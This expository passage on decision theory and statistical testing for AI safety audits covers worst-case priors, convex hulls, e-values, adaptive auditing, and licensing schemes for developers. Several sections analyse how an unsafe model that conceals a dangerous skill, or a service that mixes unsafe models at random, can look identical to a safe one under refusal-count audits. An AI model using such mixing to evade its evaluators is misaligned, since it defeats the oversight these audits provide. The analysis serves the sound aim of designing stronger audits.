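An evaluator who assumes the worst about t must therefore decide whether t may depend on the result. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) model the two options as games against a bookmaker who gains whatever the player loses. In the early-choice game, the bookmaker picks a distribution from the set, both sides see the observation, and then the player acts. In the late-choice game, the bookmaker sees the observation before picking the distribution. The right strategy in the early-choice game is the plan with the best worst case, chosen before the observation, while in the late-choice game it is to update on the observation and then choose the action with the best worst case.

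In one example, a player must predict whether Y is 0 or 1 and loses 1 point for a wrong prediction. The player knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before predicting, they see another quantity, X, which may be related to Y in any way.

- In the early-choice game, the best plan is to predict 1 whatever X turns out to be, for an average loss of 1/3.
- In the late-choice game, the bookmaker can make the probability that Y is 1 anything from 0 to 1 once X is known. The player can do no better than toss a coin, for an average loss of 1/2.

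Seeing X makes the player worse off in the late-choice game because the bookmaker sees it too. A player with only one prior never faces this problem, since the bookmaker has no other prior to choose.

Grünwald and Halpern also show when a player in the early-choice game can safely ignore an observation. Some best plan ignores it if, for every probability of the truth that the set allows, the set contains a distribution with that probability under which the observation is independent of the truth. The registry example meets this condition because t could be one half. An audit known to catch 90% of unsafe models does not meet it, and the evaluator with a range of 1% to 30% does better by using the audit's result.

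Sometimes the best advance plan neither ignores the observation nor updates on it in the usual way. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. The player picks one, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with a goat behind it and offers a switch. If the player's first pick was right, the host may use any rule to choose which goat to reveal. Suppose switching costs a small fee. Always switching wins two times in three under every such rule, so it is the best plan in advance. A player who ignores the opened door has no reason to pay for a switch. A player who updates and then assumes the worst guards against the possibility that the two closed doors are equally likely to hide the car, and switches only about half the time.

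### Rectangular sets

The advance plan and the later choice always agree if the set of priors is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines one member's probabilities for the observations with a posterior for each observation, where each posterior can come from any member. Epstein and Schneider (2003) prove that a worst-case decision-maker has consistent preferences over time exactly when the set is rectangular and the decision-maker updates each prior in it by Bayes' rule.

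The registry set is not rectangular, because combining the 8% posterior after a remark with the 8% posterior after no remark makes the overall share of unsafe models 8%, which contradicts the registry. An evaluator could become consistent by adding all such combinations to the set, but this would discard the registry's figure, the only one they knew. Their range before reading the log would then be 0% to 8%, and they would withhold the model from the start.

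Rectangularity guarantees agreement whatever the payoffs, but the verdicts in a particular decision may agree without it. The running example's range of 1% to 30% isn't rectangular either, because the share of exposures and the posteriors rise together, yet the worst-case rule gives the same verdict before and after the audit.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* points out that a set that is rectangular for one order of learning may not be for another, so the evaluator also has to specify what they will learn and when. This matters for a staged release, in which each stage provides information for the next. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that when decisions are made in many steps under worst-case assumptions, only rectangular sets let the planner solve the problem one step at a time for every choice of rewards, starting point and discounting of the future.

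### Committing before the test or deciding after it

"Assume the worst" is therefore an incomplete standard until the evaluator says when the assumption applies. In the registry example, two evaluators use the same set of priors and the same decision rule. One commits in advance to deploying models of this kind, whatever their logs show, and gains 0.16 per model on average. The other reads each log and then assumes the worst, so she withholds every model and gains nothing.

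The early-choice game describes the registry case better because training has already determined whether unsafe models tend to make the remark, and t cannot change after the evaluator reads the log. The late-choice game would fit better if someone could exploit the result, such as a developer who reads the log and then chooses which version of the model to release.

An evaluator may have another reason to decide after reading the log. If a model remarks that it is in a test and later causes harm, critics will ask why the evaluator released it when the risk could have been 8%, and they may not accept the average over all the logs as an answer. Lim and Park propose criteria for people who want an advance plan they can defend against such criticism. The evaluator decides beforehand which beliefs they would consider after each possible result, then plans by assuming the worst of those beliefs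 for each result. Under these criteria, an evaluator who would consider anything from 0% to 8% after either log withholds the model both before and after reading the log, which is consistent but gives up the 0.16.

### When a free audit is unwelcome

An evaluator who knows they will decide after seeing the evidence may prefer not to see it. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* describes two urns of ten balls each, with ten black and ten white balls divided between them in unknown proportions. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a ball from it. A bet pays 3 if the ball is black and loses 1 if it is white. Before learning which urn was selected, a player has a 50% chance of winning, so the bet is worth 1. After learning which urn it is, the player can say only that the bet is worth between −1 and 3, and under the worst-case rule they refuse it. They would therefore pay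 any amount below 1 to avoid being told. The evaluator in the registry example would likewise accept a loss of up to 0.16 to avoid reading the log.

The audit in the running example cannot have this effect because it has no false alarms. At its 80% detection rate, the worst-case evaluator merely gains nothing from it.

False alarms change this. Suppose the prior is exactly 4%, and an audit flags half of the sound models and somewhere between half and all of the unsafe ones. After a flag, the probability that the model is unsafe is between 4% and 7.7%, so a worst-case evaluator withholds it. After a clean result, the probability is at most 4%, so they deploy. If the audit is in fact useless, they withhold half the models for no reason and gain 0.08 on average instead of 0.16. An evaluator who expects to act this way would decline the audit, even though it might flag every unsafe model.

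Bradley and Steele find it hard to see how paying to avoid free evidence could be sensible. They favour a more permissive rule that lets a person choose any option unless another option beats it under every prior. This rule allows people to pay to avoid evidence but never requires them to. It also gives the evaluator less guidance, because in the registry example they may either deploy or withhold the model after reading the log.

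Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* keeps the stricter rules but assumes an evaluator who is certain to follow the plan that looked best in advance. Free evidence never harms such an evaluator, because it only adds to the plans available. Without the log, the evaluator can deploy the model or withhold it. With the log, they can also deploy only if the model made the remark, or only if it didn't. Each of these extra plans is worth −0.34 in the worst case, so the evaluator ignores them and keeps the plan worth 0.16. The argument works only for evaluators who can commit to a plan, for instance by publishing their rule before the test.

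### Infra-Bayesianism

*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced in 2020, builds this kind of consistency into updating. Ordinary updating discards the possibilities that an observation has ruled out. An infra-Bayesian decision-maker records the value their plan would have had in those possibilities and adds it to the value of what they do now.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes the method. Each member of the set is an *a-measure*, which consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale factor λ and a constant b. It gives a payoff function f the value

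λE_μ[f] + b,

and the decision-maker applies the worst-case rule to these values. After an observation, each distribution keeps only the outcomes that are still possible, and b increases by the expected payoff of those that are not. A final rescaling does not affect the choice. If the set has only one member, the method is the same as Bayes' rule.

In the registry example, suppose the evaluator plans to deploy the model whatever the log shows, and then reads that the model made the remark. Deploying contributes 0.5 − 0.84t from models that make the remark, and the constant contributes −0.34 + 0.84t from those that don't. The terms in t cancel, so deploying is worth 0.16 in every case. Withholding leaves only the constant, which is −0.34 in the worst case. The evaluator therefore deploys, as planned. This calculation requires knowing what they would have done after the other result, which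 ordinary updating doesn't require.

The 2026 paper tests the method on *bandit* problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. With a single a-measure, the agent behaved exactly like a Bayesian one in four such problems. In another problem, the chance of a reward could change at every step, but only between 30% and 70% for one arm and between 40% and 80% for the other. The agent always chose the arm with the 40% minimum, and would have done so however often the other arm paid out. The paper defends this apparent belief inertia as correct because an adversary could be setting the payouts. A Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice. The Bayesian agents that did worse had priors concentrated entirely on one corner of the range.

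In the main experiment, the agent can learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability of 70% and the other with a probability of 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better but none to whether the world is risky. Regret compares the agent with someone who knows the true world.

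| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on "risky" | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on "risky" | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent matched a Bayesian with the right prior and did far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In the mostly safe setting, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's, because it kept choosing the worse arm to avoid a trap that was rarely there. The Bayesian's prior had to be very wrong for it to do so badly in the mostly risky setting. The regret figures imply that the trapped arm causes a catastrophe on about 1% of pulls. At that rate, a Bayesian that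 knew which arm was better would avoid that arm if it gave "risky" a probability above about 4%.

The experiments compare the infra-Bayesian agent only with Bayesian ones, so they don't show whether the added constant improves on a worst-case agent that updates each prior in the ordinary way. The constant should matter most when an early decision affects later ones, but the paper leaves such multi-step problems for future work.

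## How convexity limits what a test can tell apart

The audit in the running example tests for one unsafe disposition, but a real threat model lists several. A test that could catch any one of them alone may not be able to catch all of them together. Whether the test can catch them all depends on mixtures of the models' evidence distributions.

### Kraft's theorem

*Total variation* measures how different two evidence distributions P and Q are. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event A:

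d(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no result can occur under both. In the running example it equals the audit's detection rate, 0.8. The evaluator therefore cannot flag the unsafe model more than 80 percentage points more often than the sound one, whatever rule they use to interpret the result.

Now let U be a set of unsafe evidence distributions and S a set of safe ones. A test φ gives each possible result a probability, from 0 to 1, of flagging the model. Kraft proved in 1955 that some test satisfies

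min over P in U of E_P[φ] ≥ ε + max over Q in S of E_Q[φ]

exactly when

d(conv U, conv S) ≥ ε.

Here ε is a positive margin, "conv" stands for the convex hull, and the distance between two sets is the distance between their closest members. In words, a test can flag every unsafe model more often than any safe one, by a margin of ε, exactly when the two convex hulls are at least ε apart. *Power Bounds and Efficiency Loss for Asymptotically Optimal Tests in IV Regression* (2026) stresses that this limit is exact and that randomised tests cannot beat it. (*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the required distance as 2ε, which would fit a distance measured from 0 to 2.)

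Convex hulls matter because expected values are linear, as Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2026) explain in *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses*. A test's chance of flagging a mixture of models is the weighted average of its chances of flagging each model. If it flags every unsafe model at least 90% of the time, the same is true of every mixture of unsafe models. If it flags every safe model at most 10% of the time, that limit also holds for every mixture of safe models. Any margin between the two sets therefore holds between their hulls, and it can't exceed the distance between the closest safe and unsafe mixtures.

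The other direction uses a minimax theorem, like the one behind the least favourable prior. Some test that is best at telling apart the two closest mixtures achieves the same margin against every model in the two sets. The lowest possible sum of the worst false-alarm rate and the worst miss rate is therefore 1 minus the distance between those mixtures, or 0.2 in the running example.

Suppose an audit gives each model a harm score between 0 and 1, and the evaluator knows only that safe models average at most 0.2 and unsafe ones at least 0.7. By a result of Larsson and colleagues, the best test of a single score flags the model with probability equal to the score. This flags safe models at most 20% of the time and unsafe ones at least 70% of the time, a margin of 0.5. No test can guarantee a larger margin, because the models might produce only scores of 0 and 1.

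Kraft's theorem has a technical condition that always holds when an audit has finitely many possible results but can fail for continuous measurements. For example, one model might always return the same number between 0 and 1, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance, while another returns a new random number in that range each time. The distance between the hulls is 1, yet the evaluator cannot tell the models apart from a single output. Larsson and colleagues remove the condition by adding further limit points to the hulls, which reduces the distance to 0 here. With two outputs, the evaluator can tell the models apart because only the second model returns two different numbers.

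### A safe model between two unsafe ones

Suppose a safe model refuses 50% of borderline requests of some kind. One unsafe disposition refuses 90% of them, which conceals a dangerous skill, and another refuses only 10%. If the evaluator sends one request, each model can be represented by its chance of refusing, a point between 0 and 1. The safe model is 0.4 away from each unsafe one, so an evaluator looking for only one of them would learn something from the reply. But the convex hull of the two unsafe points is the whole segment from 0.1 to 0.9, with the safe model at its midpoint.

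A single query is useless here. Suppose the test flags a refusal with probability a and an answer with probability b. It then flags the unsafe models with probabilities 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b. The average of these is 0.5a + 0.5b, which is the chance of flagging the safe model. The test therefore can't flag both unsafe models more often than the safe one.

A Bayesian can avoid this result by giving the unsafe dispositions unequal weights. If nine in ten unsafe models are of the kind that refuses 90% of requests, an unsafe model refuses 82% of the time on average. If the model being tested answers, the probability that it is unsafe falls from a prior of 10% to 3.8%, and the evaluator deploys it. But an evaluator who has no basis for any weights must allow for equal ones, which keep the probability at 10% whether the model answers or refuses.

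### Ten queries to the same model

More queries help if the model's disposition stays fixed. Suppose the evaluator sends ten requests and flags the model unless it refuses between 3 and 7 of them.

| Refusals out of 10 | Safe model | Model that refuses 90% | Model that refuses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 5.5% | Almost 0% | 93.0% |
| 3 to 7 | 89.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| 8 to 10 | 5.5% | 93.0% | Almost 0% |

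The test raises a false alarm 11% of the time and misses 7% of unsafe models of either kind. Its margin of 0.82 equals the distance between the safe distribution and the hull of the unsafe ones, so no other test of ten replies has a larger margin. With the payoffs of the running example, deploying only unflagged models is worth 0.66 if the prior probability that a model is unsafe is 10%, and 0.20 if it is 30%, so even the worst-case evaluator would use this audit.

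Now suppose the model redraws its disposition at every query, as a service does if it sends each request at random to one of two underlying models. It refuses each request with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, independently of the others. Its replies have the same distribution as the safe model's, so we can't distinguish it from the safe model by counting refusals, however many queries we make.

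The two cases correspond to different mixtures. Suppose A and B are the unsafe distributions for one query, and Aⁿ is the distribution for n independent queries to a model that keeps disposition A. The hull of Aⁿ and Bⁿ contains ½Aⁿ + ½Bⁿ, in which one coin toss picks the disposition for the whole audit. It does not contain (½A + ½B)ⁿ, in which a new toss picks the disposition for every query. In ten queries, the single toss usually leads to about one refusal or about nine, while repeated tosses usually lead to about five. In *Testing exchangeability*, Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) warn against confusing these mixtures and illustrate the difference with coins that land heads 30% and 70% of the time.

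The players with fixed and changing urns differed in the same way, but here the evaluator may be able to use the difference. If the service picks an underlying model once per conversation, the evaluator can send two requests in each conversation. The two replies match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% for the safe model. An evaluator who sends only one request per conversation can't detect this difference.

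### Bets against a hypothesis

Statisticians have recently developed tests in the form of bets, which suit audits with no fixed length. An *e-value* is the payout X of a bet against a hypothesis, for a stake of 1. The payout depends on the test results and is never negative. It is valid if

E_P[X] ≤ 1 for every distribution P that the hypothesis allows,

so the bet makes no money on average if the hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, the payout then reaches 20 at most 5% of the time. An evaluator who wants to clear a model bets against the hypothesis that it is unsafe, and a large payout is evidence of safety.

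Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023), in *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses*, ask when such a bet can also be powerful. They call a bet powerful if the expected logarithm of its payout is positive whenever the alternative is true, so that a bettor who keeps reinvesting grows rich. For finite sets of distributions, they prove that a valid and powerful e-value exists exactly when the convex hulls of the hypothesis and the alternative do not intersect. The same result holds for p-values, the more familiar measure of evidence, if the tester may also use outside randomness.

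An e-value is *exact* if its average is 1, not merely at most 1, under every distribution in the hypothesis. This stricter standard requires the hull of the alternative to avoid the *span* of the hypothesis, which also contains combinations with negative weights. In one of their examples, restated in terms of refusals, the unsafe models refuse 10% and 20% of requests and the safe one refuses 30%. The safe model is outside the unsafe models' hull, which runs from 10% to 20%, but it is in their span because 0.3 = 2 × 0.2 − 1 × 0.1.

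A valid bet could pay 1.5 for a refusal and 0.875 for an answer. Its average payout is 0.94 for the model that refuses 10% of the time, 1 for the one that refuses 20%, and 1.06 for the safe model. An exact bet would have to average 1 at both 10% and 20%, which is possible only if it pays 1 whether the model refuses or answers.

With two queries, an exact bet becomes possible. Zhang and colleagues give one that pays about 1.009 for no refusals, 0.939 for one and 1.338 for two. Used repeatedly, it makes money less than a tenth as fast as two rounds of the bet that is only valid. A safety evaluator needs only validity, because an average payout below 1 for some unsafe models makes the audit stricter on them.

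Zhang and colleagues also prove that enough repeated trials can distinguish the hypothesis from the alternative whenever the hypothesis contains finitely many distributions and the alternative is a single distribution outside that set. In the refusal example, where unsafe models refuse 90% or 10% of the time, two queries are again enough. The evaluator can place a bet that pays 2.78 if the two replies differ and 0.61 if they match. With either unsafe model, the replies differ 18% of the time, so the average payout is 1. With the safe model, they differ 50% of the time, so the average is 1.69.

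### Audits that run continuously

Evaluators often watch results as they arrive and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. Stopping this way invalidates an ordinary p-value, because someone who checks it after every observation will eventually reject a true hypothesis. An *e-process* avoids this problem because it is a nonnegative running score whose average value at stopping is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, whatever stopping rule the evaluator uses.

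The obvious way to build one is to reinvest the winnings in a new bet after each query, with every bet fair or worse for the evaluator if the hypothesis is true. The evaluator's wealth is then a *test supermartingale*. This approach fails in the refusal example. A bet on the next reply that pays r for a refusal and c for an answer must satisfy 0.9r + 0.1c ≤ 1 and 0.1r + 0.9c ≤ 1. Averaging the two conditions gives 0.5r + 0.5c ≤ 1, so the bet has no expected profit on the safe model either.

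Ramdas and colleagues trace this to *fork-convexity*, a version of convexity for sequences. A set of distributions is fork-convex if following one member for a while, then using the results so far to switch to another member or a mixture, always gives a distribution in the set. Fork-convexity is closely related to rectangularity, which makes worst-case plans consistent over time. Any test supermartingale for a set is also one for its fork-convex hull, so it has no power against anything in that hull. The fork-convex hull of the two unsafe dispositions includes the model that redraws at every query, whose replies look just like the safe model's.

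The evaluator can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to settle bets only after every second query, using the bet on whether the two replies differ. The other is to compute two likelihood ratios after each query, each comparing the safe disposition with a different unsafe one, and keep the smaller. If the model has either unsafe disposition, the smaller ratio is no greater than the ratio for that disposition, which averages at most 1. Ramdas and colleagues use the same idea for larger sets.

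Suppose the evaluator clears a model when the running payout reaches 20. An unsafe model with a fixed disposition reaches that threshold at most 5% of the time.

| Method | How soon safe models pass | The 5% limit still holds if the model redraws its disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Fair bet on every reply | At most 5% ever pass | At every query |
| Bet on each pair of replies | Half within 18 queries | Between pairs only |
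| Smaller of two likelihood ratios | Half within 9 queries | Not at all |

The faster methods are faster because they assume more about the model. An evaluator who uses the likelihood ratios would soon clear a service that switches at random between two unsafe models. If the disposition is fixed, though, and the smaller of the two ratios is 20, the replies are at least 20 times as likely under the safe disposition as under any mixture of the unsafe ones. With break-even odds of 1 to 20 that the model is unsafe, this justifies deployment at any prior probability of unsafety up to 50%, however that probability is divided between the two unsafe dispositions.

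The evaluator can partly check whether the disposition stays fixed. If it does, every ordering of the same replies is equally likely, a property called exchangeability. Ramdas and colleagues prove that the fork-convex hull of all fixed refusal rates contains every possible distribution of yes-or-no sequences, so no test supermartingale can detect any departure from a fixed rate, but their e-process can detect many. In a simulation where the chance of heads rose from 10% to 40% after 5,000 tosses, the e-process's value exceeded 10²⁰. They also used it on 4,404 days of London weather to reject the hypothesis that wet and dry days come in random order. The e-process would not detect a model that redraws its disposition at every query, because that model's replies are indistinguishable from those produced by a fixed rate of 50%.

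### Why discarding data can help

The bet on pairs uses only whether two replies match and ignores which came first. Discarding information can give a test more power because, as *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains, a tester who sees less has fewer possible stopping rules for the test to guard against. Vovk calls this "the power of forgetting" and used it to build a test supermartingale for exchangeability from a reduced record.

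However, the evaluator must really forget. Suppose they look at the first reply, stop the audit at once if it is a refusal, and otherwise complete the pair. For the model that refuses 90% of requests, the average payout rises from 1 to about 1.16, because the evaluator now completes the pair mainly when the bet is likely to pay. The payout is then no longer a valid e-value. But according to *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023), the false-alarm limit still holds under this kind of stopping. The unsafe model's payout still has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator may look early if they only check whether the payout has reached that threshold. They may not treat the payout at an arbitrary stopping point as a fair measure of evidence or multiply it by the payout from another audit.

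*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) counts this as a practical drawback, since the main attraction of such methods is the freedom to look at the data and stop at any time. It describes adjustments that restore the full guarantee and examines how much power they lose. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that giving up this freedom is unnecessary for testing exchangeability when the possible results form a known, discrete list, because an e-process on the full record then seems to do at least as well. Refusals are results of this kind. For a fixed disposition, the smaller likelihood ratio is faster than the bet on pairs and can safely be checked after every reply. The main reason to prefer the bet on pairs is that the disposition may change between conversations.

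### Auditors who choose their next question

Red-teamers also choose each test case in light of earlier results. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, apply e-processes to audits of this kind, which often have only 10 to 50 cases. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs, making up at least a chosen share of all inputs, on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. They then test two hypotheses:

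- The *model's null* is that no failure mode exists.
- The *auditor's null* is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on groups where the system fails.

Rejecting the model's null proves that the system has a failure mode, whereas rejecting the auditor's null means that it has passed this particular audit.

For a threshold of 80%, an auditor who suspects that a group has a success rate of 60% could multiply their wealth by 0.75 after each success and by 2 after each failure. If every group has a success rate of at least 80%, the average multiplier is at most 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1 whichever group the auditor tests next, so the auditor can switch groups as often as they like. In a group where the system succeeds 60% of the time, wealth reaches 20 after about 29 cases. Fork-convexity does not weaken this test, because the null hypothesis already allows the success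 rate to change between cases as long as it stays at or above 80%.

Zhou and colleagues improve on this simple bet by estimating the failure rate as results come in. They also spread the stake over different starting points, in case the auditor needs time to find a weakness. They tested the methods on science questions with simulated failures in chemistry. An auditor who knew where the failures were could prove the system faulty with 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who learned as they went needed more cases but did much better than auditors who fixed their plan in advance, who often passed faulty systems.

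They also audited a language-model pipeline that extracts social information from clinical notes, such as whether a patient has stable housing. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, above the 83% threshold, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without knowing which category each query belonged to.

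Passing an audit is harder to establish than failing one. Zhou and colleagues prove that until the budget is spent, no anytime-valid test can reject the auditor's null, even when it is false, with probability above the permitted error rate (5% in their experiments), because the auditor might still find something. Even a pass at the end supports a claim about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failure mode that exists. They warn against such claims when the auditor is weak. Their experiments considered only groups that make up at least 5% of inputs, so a trigger that appears in one input in 1,000 could be catastrophic without counting as a failure mode.

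### What mixing costs at each layer

Adding every mixture to a set of priors never changes a worst-case evaluator's choice, but adding every mixture to the set of unsafe evidence distributions can make it include the distribution of a safe model, which the test should not flag. In the refusal example, any single query that flags both unsafe dispositions at least 80% of the time must also flag the safe model at least 80% of the time.

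A regulator who writes a rule about evidence distributions faces the same problem. Singh and colleagues' licensing theorem requires the non-compliant distributions to form a closed, convex set, and they note that a regulator can obtain such a set by banning their whole convex hull. This excludes every non-compliant provider, but also compliant providers whose models lie inside the hull. With one query per model, the ban would cover every refusal rate from 10% to 90%, including the safe model's. With ten queries to a model whose disposition stays fixed, the hull contains only mixtures of the two unsafe patterns, so the regulator could ban all of it without banning the safe model.

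## What an audit rule can achieve when developers respond to it

So far, the evaluator has judged whichever model arrived. But developers choose which models to submit, and they usually know more about them than the evaluator does. This can make the evaluator's problem harder, because a lenient rule attracts bad models. It might also make the problem easier, because an evaluator who cannot settle on a prior between 1% and 30% could try to learn the odds of hidden misbehaviour from the developer.

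### Buying a probability from an expert

Olszewski and Sandroni (2007), in *Contracts and uncertainty*, proved that paying experts for a stated probability is not enough on its own to screen out uninformed experts. Suppose an evaluator wants to know the probability that a model will cause a serious incident in its first year of release. An expert states a probability now, and a year later the contract pays or charges the expert according to that statement and whether an incident occurred. An informed expert knows the true probability, and an uninformed one knows nothing about it. The evaluator wants a contract that informed experts accept and uninformed ones refuse.

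No such contract exists, even under assumptions that favour the evaluator. Olszewski and Sandroni suppose that informed experts always tell the truth and that the evaluator is willing to pay a great deal. They also suppose that uninformed experts accept only if they would expect to gain under every possible true probability, which amounts to the worst-case rule with priors from 0% to 100%.

One of their contracts pays as follows for three of the possible statements:

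| Stated probability | Payment if an incident happens | Payment if none happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.4 | +1.1 |
| 50% | +1.35 | −1.15 |
| 100% | +1.1 | −0.4 |

An informed expert gains at least 0.1 on average, whatever the true probability. An uninformed expert who makes any single statement could lose 0.4 or more. But if they toss a coin to choose between "0%" and "100%", they gain 0.35 on average whether or not an incident happens, so they accept the contract too.

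The general proof treats the contract as a game between the expert and Nature. If Nature had to reveal the probability first, the expert could state it and gain, because the contract rewards informed experts at every probability. The minimax theorem, which also produced the least favourable prior, allows the order to be reversed. An expert who doesn't know what Nature picked can therefore guarantee at least as much by choosing statements at random in some suitable way. The result holds even when the evaluator can base payments on an endless series of outcomes, as long as the contract limits the size of the payments.

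### Experts worth paying

Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011) argue in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* that knowing a hidden probability does not make someone a valuable expert. Screening becomes possible when the evaluator only needs to attract experts whose knowledge would improve the decision. The paper restricts the set of distributions that an informed expert might report, and its conditions for screening relate to the convexity of that set.

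The minimax argument shows that screening out uninformed experts requires a gap in the set of possible probabilities. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of an incident is either 10% or 90%. Under the contract, the expert says "unlikely" or "likely", gains 1 if the outcome matches and loses 2 if it doesn't. An informed expert is right 90% of the time and gains 0.7 on average. An uninformed expert who tosses a coin is right half the time and loses 0.5 on average. Any other way of choosing does at least as badly in one of the two cases, so uninformed experts refuse the contract.

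If 50% is also a possibility, an informed expert who knows that the chance is 50% also loses 0.5 on average, so the evaluator has to pay at least 0.5 more to attract them. That is enough to attract the coin-tosser as well. The informed expert is also less useful in this case, because an evaluator who gave equal weight to 10% and 90% already put the chance of an incident at 50%, and hearing "50%" would not change their decision.

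More generally, an uninformed expert's average payment is linear in the probabilities, so if Nature can choose any distribution in the set, it can in effect choose any mixture of them. If the set is convex, every mixture is a distribution that some informed expert might know, so the contract must pay an expert who knows it. If the set is closed and a mixture is missing, the evaluator can write a contract that pays the expert on average at every distribution in the set but costs the expert money at the missing mixture. An uninformed expert who assumes the worst will then refuse the contract.

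This contract deters people who recognise that they have no information, but not people who are overconfident. In the 10%-or-90% example, anyone more than about 71% sure of either answer would accept it, whether or not they had good reason to be that sure.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, get round the original result in another way, by letting informed experts investigate further. In their example, an expert receives 250, names one of two outcomes that will not occur, and pays back 600 if that outcome occurs. Someone who guesses loses 50 on average. An expert who thinks the outcomes equally likely would also expect to lose 50, but can spend 50 on a check that is right three times in four, and then gains 50 on average. The contract therefore attracts people who can investigate, which in a safety evaluation would mean those able to run further tests.

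Screening contracts can also compare two experts. Under the contract in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (2019), an uninformed expert loses money in the worst case, when the other expert is informed. The evaluator has to design the contract for the particular pair, and two uninformed experts can still secure a payment by making identical forecasts. An evaluator who consulted two laboratories would therefore need some assurance that they had not copied each other.

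### Charging for the chance to pass

A developer seeking approval doesn't have to state a probability. The decision to apply can reveal what the developer believes, if applying costs something.

Suppose release is worth 10 to the developer, whether or not the model is sound. An unsafe model has a one-in-five chance of passing the 80% audit, so applying is worth 2 to a developer with an unsafe model and 10 to one with a sound model. A fee of 3 deters developers who know their models are unsafe and leaves those with sound models a profit of 7.

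The fee changes the prior by keeping some unsafe models away. In the worst case, 30 of every 100 models are unsafe, too many for a clean result to justify deployment. If the fee keeps away 13 of those 30, 17 of the remaining 87 are unsafe, or 19.5%. That is just under the 20% limit, so the evaluator can deploy after a clean result.

Many developers won't know whether their models are unsafe. A developer who thinks its model is unsafe with probability p expects to earn 10(1 − p) + 2p = 10 − 8p from applying, so a fee of 3 deters only those who think their model is at least 87.5% likely to be unsafe. A fee of 8.4 deters everyone above 20%. If developers judge their own models accurately, the evaluator can then deploy after every clean result without choosing a prior. The fee doesn't deter developers who are wrongly confident that their models are safe.

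A test without a suitable fee can have the opposite effect. Singh and colleagues note that if the chance of approving a bad model is public, developers have a reason to submit borderline or bad models whenever that chance is worth more than the fee. In their simulation, the fee is 15% of the market's value, so developers submit many bad models once the test approves more than 15% of them. But if the test is so strict that good models also pass less than 15% of the time, nobody applies. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) models how an approval threshold affects participation and reporting. In this model, the regulator's errors change direction predictably at a critical threshold that the regulator can compute. Public data on drug approvals were consistent with the model's predictions.

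### The licensing theorem

Singh and colleagues turn the fee into a general scheme. A *licence* π gives the developer an amount π(z), between 0 and a cap R, that depends on the test result z. It could be the highest price at which the developer may sell the service. The regulator publishes a menu of licences and charges an entry fee C, which is less than R. Each developer knows their own model's evidence distribution and enters only if some licence on the menu is worth more than C on average. The regulator wants two things:

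- *Obedience*: if P is a non-compliant evidence distribution, then E_P[π] ≤ C for every licence on the menu.
- *Feasibility*: if Q is compliant, then E_Q[π] > C for at least one licence.

Singh and colleagues define the perfect market outcome as one in which every non-compliant developer stays out and every compliant one enters. They prove that a menu that achieves this outcome exists exactly when the non-compliant distributions form a credal set.

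A menu can deter exactly the developers whose distributions lie in a given set only if that set is closed and convex. For a single licence, the condition E_P[π] ≤ C is linear in P, so the distributions that satisfy it form a closed half-space, meaning one side of a flat boundary, including the boundary itself. The menu deters only developers whose distributions satisfy the condition for every licence. Those distributions form an intersection of closed half-spaces, which is always closed and convex.

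The converse uses the separating-hyperplane theorem. If the forbidden set is closed and convex and Q lies outside it, a flat boundary can pass between them. In other words, there is a function h of the test result whose average is at most some number m under every forbidden distribution and more than m under Q. The regulator turns h into a licence by setting

π(z) = C + α(h(z) − m),

with α positive but small enough to keep every payment between 0 and R. Forbidden models then earn at most C on average, while Q earns more. A menu with one such licence for each compliant Q satisfies both conditions.

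Suppose a regulator forbids lending models that approve 20% of applications or fewer. It can enforce this rule with a single observation by offering a licence that has a fee of 1 and pays 5 if a randomly chosen application is approved and 0 otherwise. A model that approves 10% earns 0.5 on average, which is less than the fee, while one that approves 30% earns 1.5. No menu of licences can enforce the earlier rule, which also forbade approving more than 80%. Any licence that keeps out lenders approving 10% and 90% also keeps out an honest lender approving 50%, because the honest lender's average payment is halfway between theirs. A menu that admits the honest lender also admits the company that tosses a coin between the two bad models.

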